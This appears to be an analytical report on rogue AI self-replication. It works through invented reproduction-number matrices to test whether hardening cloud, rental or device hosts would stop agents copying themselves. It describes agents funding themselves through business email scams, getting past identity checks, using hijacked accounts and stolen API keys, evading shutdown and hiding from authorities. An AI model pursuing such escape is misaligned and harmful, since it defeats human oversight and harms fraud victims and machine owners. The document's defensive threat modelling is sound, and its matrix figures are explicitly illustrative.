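METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) that there was no decisive barrier to AI agents acquiring computers, multiplying and evading shutdown on a large scale. It estimated that agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year from a 5% share of business email scams. They could probably get past basic identity checks with shell companies, or buy gaming GPUs from shops instead. After consulting experts, METR also concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their computers from authorities.

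Others argue that even if online fraud is hard to prevent, payments for computing power are easier to control because sellers can question buyers. Skeptics note that many legitimate companies rent or buy servers with eight H100s. Authorities would have to distinguish an agent's orders from those companies' orders, or restrict everyone.

Hardware requirements and rental costs are much greater obstacles for some models than for others. If a leading model's weights took up 5 TB, which is only a rough guess, they would fill 63 H100s, which would take eight servers of eight GPUs each. At the rental prices Air and colleagues give, those servers would cost about $4,000 to $6,000 a day. An agent would also have to steal the weights first, unless the developer had published them. Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights are public, can run on a single A100, an older GPU, for $24 to $48 a day.

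An agent that earns less than it pays in rent cannot keep spreading by renting GPUs, even if no one checks its identity. But if the income METR describes is realistic, cost would not stop a small model. At Air and colleagues' prices, $100 million would rent at least 5,700 A100s for a year. An agent using hijacked accounts would pay nothing, so cost is an obstacle only if account security is good.

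Evidence since 2024 has weakened the hardware argument most, because Qwen3.6-27B can copy itself using a single GPU. The case for identity checks is less settled because RepliBench used simplified tasks. METR's claim that agents could evade shutdown has less support because keeping access to machines was among the models' weaker skills in 2025.

Air and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle for copies that break in is finding GPU servers they can reach and exploit, because few servers on the open internet have suitable GPUs. Renting avoids this search. If companies made their GPU servers harder to break into, an agent with money might rent instead, so identity and payment checks would become more important.

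The UK AI Security Institute reported no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. People could still deliberately launch self-copying agents, and a person with a valid identity can pass a provider's checks on an agent's behalf. In that case the checks would not keep the copy out, though they might deter the person or help investigators find them.

Developers' own policies are unlikely to reduce the burden on providers. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 safety policy no longer lists autonomous replication as a capability that triggers stricter safeguards. OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay a model's release.

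Some copies may not need a cloud provider. Air and colleagues note that Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are within the 40-billion-weight limit that the research group Epoch AI uses for models that can run on a high-end gaming GPU. If copies spread directly between gaming PCs, or between the household devices that Zhou and Freeman studied, the entries of K for that spread are outside the row and column that cloud providers can lower.

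## Would hardening one host class stop AI replication? A worked calculation

The numbers in the following matrix are invented. Researchers have not measured how many machines of each class a self-copying AI agent would infect, so the example illustrates the calculation but cannot be used to predict whether a real agent would spread.

The matrix has three host classes. Cloud machines belong to large providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Rental machines are GPUs that people and companies offer through marketplaces and decentralised networks. Devices are all the other machines that an agent might break into, from office computers to TV boxes.

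| | From one cloud copy | From one rental copy | From one device copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cloud copies | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| New rental copies | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| New device copies | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Before someone removes it, a cloud copy makes 1.3 new copies on average, a rental copy 1.5 and a device copy 1.1. No class can sustain the spread by itself, because a copy makes fewer than one new copy in its own class on average (every diagonal entry is below 1), but the three together can. The growth factor, R0, is the largest solution of λ³ − 1.7λ² + 0.49λ − 0.033 = 0, which is 1.36. If all three classes hardened their machines equally, cutting new copies by 26% would stop the spread.

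### Hardening one class at a time

If the large cloud providers kept out every copy, copies would still spread within and between the other two classes, rental machines and devices. The growth factor for these two classes alone is the larger root of λ² − 1.2λ + 0.17 = 0, which is 1.04. Because this exceeds 1, the existence condition fails, and no amount of cloud hardening can stop the spread. Keeping every copy out of the cloud would still slow it a great deal, since copies would multiply by 1.4 over ten generations instead of 21.

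Hardening devices alone fails by a wider margin, because cloud and rental machines have a joint growth factor of 1.16.

The rental market is different. Cloud machines and devices have a growth factor of only 0.66 without it, so the type-reproduction number exists. To calculate it, follow one rental copy until its descendants return to the rental market. It directly infects 0.8 rental machines. It also infects 0.4 cloud machines and 0.3 devices, which infect further cloud machines and devices. If x and y are the total numbers of cloud and device copies that result before any return to the rental market, then

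x = 0.4 + 0.5x + 0.2y and y = 0.3 + 0.2x + 0.4y.

The solution is x = 1.15 cloud copies and y = 0.88 device copies. Each cloud copy infects 0.6 rental machines and each device copy infects 0.5, which adds 1.13 rental copies. The type-reproduction number is 0.8 + 1.13 = 1.93, so a 48% cut in the rental market alone is enough to stop replication.

If rental machines made up 5% of all potential hosts, protecting 48% of them would mean protecting 2.4% of all hosts, compared with 26% under uniform hardening.

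But the 48% cut has to be in total arrivals to the rental market, by every route. If 50% of copies arrive through new accounts, 20% through hijacked accounts and 30% by breaking in, identity checks alone would have to stop 97% of the copies that use new accounts. Identity checks and better account security together would affect 70% of arrivals and have to stop 69% of those.

Marketplaces could also take copies down. The threshold is the same, so if copies infect other machines at a steady rate, marketplaces would have to shorten the average life of a rental copy by 48%.

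### How one unmeasured number changes the answer

Cloud providers alone could stop the spread if a rental copy infected 0.7 other rental machines instead of 0.8. The growth factor without the cloud would then be 0.97, just low enough for the existence condition to hold. The type-reproduction number for the cloud would be 8.2, which means a cut of 88%.

| New rental copies from one rental copy | R0 | Cut needed in the cloud alone | Cut needed in the rental market alone |
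|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.25 | 68% | 42% |
| 0.70 | 1.30 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.74 | 1.32 | 97% | 47% |
| 0.80 | 1.36 | No cut is enough | 48% |

The boundary is at 0.75. R0 and the required cut for the rental market change little across it, so cloud providers could not tell from either number that their efforts alone could no longer stop the spread.

Existing experiments cannot show whether such an entry is 0.7 or 0.8, because they did not measure how many attempts each copy makes. At the 9% success rate that Air and colleagues measured for copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a copy would infect 0.7 machines if it made 7.8 attempts on average and 0.8 machines if it made 8.9. A difference of about one attempt per copy would therefore determine whether cloud providers can stop the spread alone.

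The success rates are uncertain too. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%. The Wilson method, which Air and colleagues use for their intervals, gives a 95% range of 22% to 47%. If each copy made 2.4 attempts, the entry would be 0.8 at the measured rate and between 0.52 and 1.14 across that range. At the upper end, rental machines could sustain the spread on their own.

In a real outbreak, investigators could count infections directly. They would have to trace about 1,150 rental copies to estimate an entry near 0.75 to within 0.05, assuming the number of new infections per copy followed a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. They would need more if a few copies caused most of the infections.

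Investigators could avoid estimating all nine entries by counting how many copies return to the cloud for each cloud copy, but they would have to follow the chains for a long time. The next table shows the average count in the two cases.

| Generations followed | Returning copies if the rental entry is 0.7 | Returning copies if it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 8.2 | Grows without limit |

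Estimates for bovine tuberculosis have the same weakness. *Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers* lists published reproduction numbers from 1.01 to 4.9 for cattle and from 1.025 to 1.35 for badgers. A short study could produce such numbers whether or not cattle can sustain the infection alone.

The entries for spread from devices back to the other classes also matter. *Ticks on the Run*, which models Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, has three host types, one of which catches the infection from both of the others but passes it only to its own kind. Devices would be like this if their copies could not rent or break into GPU machines. If the 0.2 and 0.5 in the device column were zero, hardening the cloud alone would be enough at 41%, even with the rental entry at 0.8. The cut needed for the rental market alone would fall to 22%.

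### When blocked copies go elsewhere

The calculations so far assume that a blocked attempt simply fails. But an agent that cannot get a rental machine may break into a device instead. Suppose that hardening blocks a fraction c of infections in the rental market and that a fraction d of the blocked copies end up on devices. The rental row shrinks by the fraction c, and the device row gains cd times the original rental row. Setting the growth factor to 1 gives

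c = 0.243/(0.503 − 0.37d).

| Share of blocked copies that move to devices | Cut needed in the rental market |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| 25% | 59% |
| 50% | 76% |
| More than about 70% | No cut is enough |

Copies would still multiply by 1.13 per generation if marketplaces made only the 48% cut they had planned and half of the blocked copies moved to devices.

At 75% displacement, for example, completely hardening the rental market would raise the number of devices infected by each copy on a device from 0.4 to about 0.78. Devices still could not sustain the spread alone, but they could together with cloud machines. An agency that watched only for a class whose own entry exceeded 1 would miss this.

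Displacement to the cloud would be worse than displacement to devices, because a cloud copy infects more machines. If half of the blocked copies moved to the cloud, the rental market would need an 89% cut to stop the spread, and if more than 57% did, no cut would be enough.

#### Displacement in earlier crackdowns

No one has measured displacement among AI agents, but researchers have studied how spammers and other online offenders respond when they lose access to a service. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues) tracked the web addresses in spam after China tightened its rules for names ending in .cn in December 2009. The registry began to require paper documents, and the lowest price for a name rose from about 15 US cents to about $10.

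Spammers almost stopped registering .cn names within days. By mid-January they were registering as many Russian .ru names as they had previously registered in .cn, and total spam volume had not changed. They also kept using .cn names in spam for about six weeks, perhaps because they had a stockpile. An agent could similarly open rental accounts before stricter identity checks began.

With displacement this complete, keeping every copy out of the rental market would lower the growth factor in the invented matrix only from 1.36 to 1.15, so replication would continue. But spammers could change the ending of a web address very cheaply, whereas an agent that can pay for a GPU may not be able to break into a device or run its model there. Displacement from the rental market to devices could therefore be much lower.

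An agent might also try another marketplace first. That would make hardening less effective, but it would not count as displacement between classes, because both marketplaces belong to the rental class.

Displacement can also take time. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines police action against "booters", websites that customers pay to knock other people's websites or internet connections offline. In December 2022 police seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest services. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% but recovered within about six weeks. Some of the fall may have been seasonal, since attacks often decline around Christmas.

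Of the 48 services, 23 never returned, and the rest got 80–90% fewer visits than before. Vu and colleagues suggest that new services may have replaced them, or that customers found other ways to attack. After police seized another 13 addresses in May 2023, all of those services came back and the number of attacks hardly changed.

A similar delay among AI agents could make hardening appear to work at first. Suppose marketplaces achieve a 65% cut. If only 25% of blocked copies move to devices, the number of copies falls by about 3% per generation. If agents later become better at using devices and 75% of blocked copies move there, the number grows by 13% per generation, even though the marketplaces still block as many attempts as before. Defenders would have to keep counting copies in all three classes to notice this growth.

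Takedown may cause less displacement than hardening, because a copy that has stopped running cannot try another class of machine. In the example with 50% displacement, marketplaces that had hardened by 48% could stop the spread by also shortening the lives of rental copies by 35%. Takedown would have less of an advantage if people were deliberately launching the agents, since they could start new copies elsewhere, much as booter operators opened new websites.

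### Devices that can sustain the spread

If each device copy infects 1.1 other devices instead of 0.4, perhaps because small models have improved or owners rarely check their devices, R0 rises to 1.56. The table compares the two cases, assuming no displacement.

| Classes that harden | Cut needed if a device copy infects 0.4 devices | Cut needed if it infects 1.1 devices |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 26% | 36% |
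| Cloud and rental | 32% | No cut is enough |
| Rental and devices | 37% | 45% |
| Cloud and devices | 62% | 66% |
| Rental only | 48% | No cut is enough |
| Cloud only | No cut is enough | No cut is enough |
| Devices only | No cut is enough | No cut is enough |

In the second case, hardening any one class alone can't stop the spread. Hardening both cloud providers and rental marketplaces can't stop it either, because copies on devices would keep multiplying by 1.1 per generation even if no other machine could host them. But hardening both could slow the spread, so that copies multiply by about 2.6 over ten generations instead of almost 90.

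In the first column, hardening either the cloud or devices alone fails, but hardening both works at 62%, because neither class's copies can then make up for losses in the other.

Controlling only the rental market cannot stop the spread once each copy on a device infects an average of 0.92 other devices, because devices and cloud machines can then sustain it together, even though devices alone could not. The required cut in the rental market rises well before that point. If copies on devices improved as much as the small models in Anthropic's tests, whose success rate rose from 45% to as much as 84%, each would infect an average of 0.75 other devices instead of 0.4, and the required cut would rise from 48% to 70%.

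When the device entry is 1.1, rental marketplaces and device owners don't have to make equal cuts. Let a be the fraction of infections that still gets through to rental machines and b the fraction that still gets through to devices. Using the method that Lewis and colleagues apply to two simultaneous controls, the threshold is

1.28a + 1.18b − 1.17ab = 1.

| Cut in the rental market | Cut needed in devices |
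|---|---|
| 45% | 45% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 26% |
| 100% | 15% |

A larger cut at marketplaces can therefore replace part of the cut on devices, and may be easier to achieve than persuading millions of people to secure their TV boxes. But devices still need a cut of at least 15%, however large the cut at marketplaces. Manufacturers might achieve some of this by shipping devices with better default settings.

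### When machines without GPUs depend on GPU hosts

A matrix like this assumes every infected machine can spread the agent by itself. But copies of the worm that Guan and colleagues tested could spread from machines without GPUs only if a GPU host served them. The infections those copies cause should therefore count towards the GPU hosts that serve them.

Five of the 33 machines in that network, or about 15%, were GPU hosts. In another invented example, a GPU host can direct ten successful takeovers before defenders clear it. It carries out four of these itself, and the machines it serves carry out the other six. The count below assumes that 15% of the machines taken over are GPU hosts.

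| Who carries out the takeovers | Takeovers per GPU host | New GPU hosts |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU host itself | 4 | 0.6 |
| Machines without GPUs that it serves | 6 | 0.9 |
| Total | 10 | 1.5 |

Each GPU host leads to 1.5 new GPU hosts, so cutting new GPU hosts by one third stops the spread. Defenders do not have to protect the other machines, even though they make up 85% of the network. Clearing GPU hosts in two thirds of the usual time would have the same effect, if each host directs takeovers at a steady rate.

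Investigators who recorded only which machine attacked which would attribute 0.6 new GPU hosts to each GPU host and treat the other machines as independent sources. Some of those machines might stay infected for a long time, switch from one GPU host to another and each infect 1.2 more machines without GPUs. Using 1.2 as an entry of K would wrongly imply that these machines are a reservoir and that protecting GPU hosts alone is useless. The number would fall to zero once there were no GPU hosts left to serve them.

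The same correction could change the conclusion in the three-class example. If copies on devices rely entirely on models in the cloud and the rental market, they are not a reservoir, even if each one takes over an average of 1.1 other devices while it has a model to use. Cloud providers and rental marketplaces could then stop the spread together.

Displacement also matters much less. Suppose that when hardening protects a GPU host, the worm uses the time saved to take over another machine, so each GPU host still directs ten takeovers. The required cut rises only from 33% to 37%, because most replacement targets have no GPU and cannot sustain the worm.

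The estimate of 1.5 assumes that the worm installs its model on every GPU host it takes over. Guan and colleagues tested that step separately and found that it succeeded 69% of the time. If the ten takeovers included failed installations at that rate, each GPU host would lead to only 1.03 new working ones, and a cut of about 3% would be enough. The number of takeovers a real GPU host could direct is unknown, so the true figure could be well above or below this.

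Defenders would have to count all GPU hosts, including outside hosts like those the shared pool represented in the trials. A company that cleared all its own GPU hosts would not stop such a worm unless it also blocked connections to the outside hosts.

### Small models and bought inference

The advantage of protecting only GPU hosts disappears if other machines can run a capable model themselves. Suppose that each GPU host still directs ten takeovers, but each infected machine without a GPU now also directs y takeovers with a small model of its own. If 15% of all new victims are GPU hosts, the type-reproduction number for GPU hosts becomes

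T = 1.5 + 1.275y/(1 − 0.85y).

| Takeovers that a machine without a GPU directs itself | Cut needed in GPU hosts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1.0 | 90% |
| 1.2 | No cut is enough |

A machine without a GPU could therefore take over about one-eighth as many other machines as a GPU host does and still become part of a reservoir. It could be very slow, as long as it stayed infected long enough to take over slightly more than one other machine. Because such machines are so common, even 0.2 takeovers each would noticeably increase the protection GPU hosts need.

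Better small models would first affect computers with gaming GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that a single top-end gaming GPU, which costs less than $2,500, can run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It also estimates that open-weight models of any size have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. If the 6-to-12-month lag for gaming GPUs applies to self-copying, models that run on them would match the 81% success rate of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, between August 2026 and February 2027.

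The lag could be longer, because developers of small models may tune them to do well on particular benchmarks. Gaming GPUs are also much more powerful than TV boxes, so this forecast does not apply to most household devices. But if it is right, defenders would have to protect more machines. If the share of machines that could run the model doubled from 15% to 30%, and each could still direct ten takeovers, a GPU host would lead to three new GPU hosts. The required cut would rise from 33% to 67%, and it would apply to twice as many machines.

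An agent could also buy inference, paying another company to run a model and return its answers, or get it with stolen API keys, the credentials programs use to reach commercial models. Copies on machines without GPUs could then keep spreading after defenders had cleared every infected GPU host. In the table, y would be the number of takeovers each machine directs with bought or stolen inference. At y = 1.2, protecting only GPU hosts would again fail to stop the spread.

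When an agent buys inference instead of running a small model on a TV box, the company that runs the model can also intervene by cancelling a key, limiting its use or training the model to refuse. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, GPT-5.4 refused the task in 46 of 82 runs, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40. An agent could also buy from companies that host open-weight models, so if one company cancels its keys, it might just switch to another.

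If inference companies together reduced the number of takeovers per machine from 1.0 to 0.2, the required cut in GPU hosts would fall from 90% to 45%. But these companies could not switch off small models that run on the infected machines themselves.
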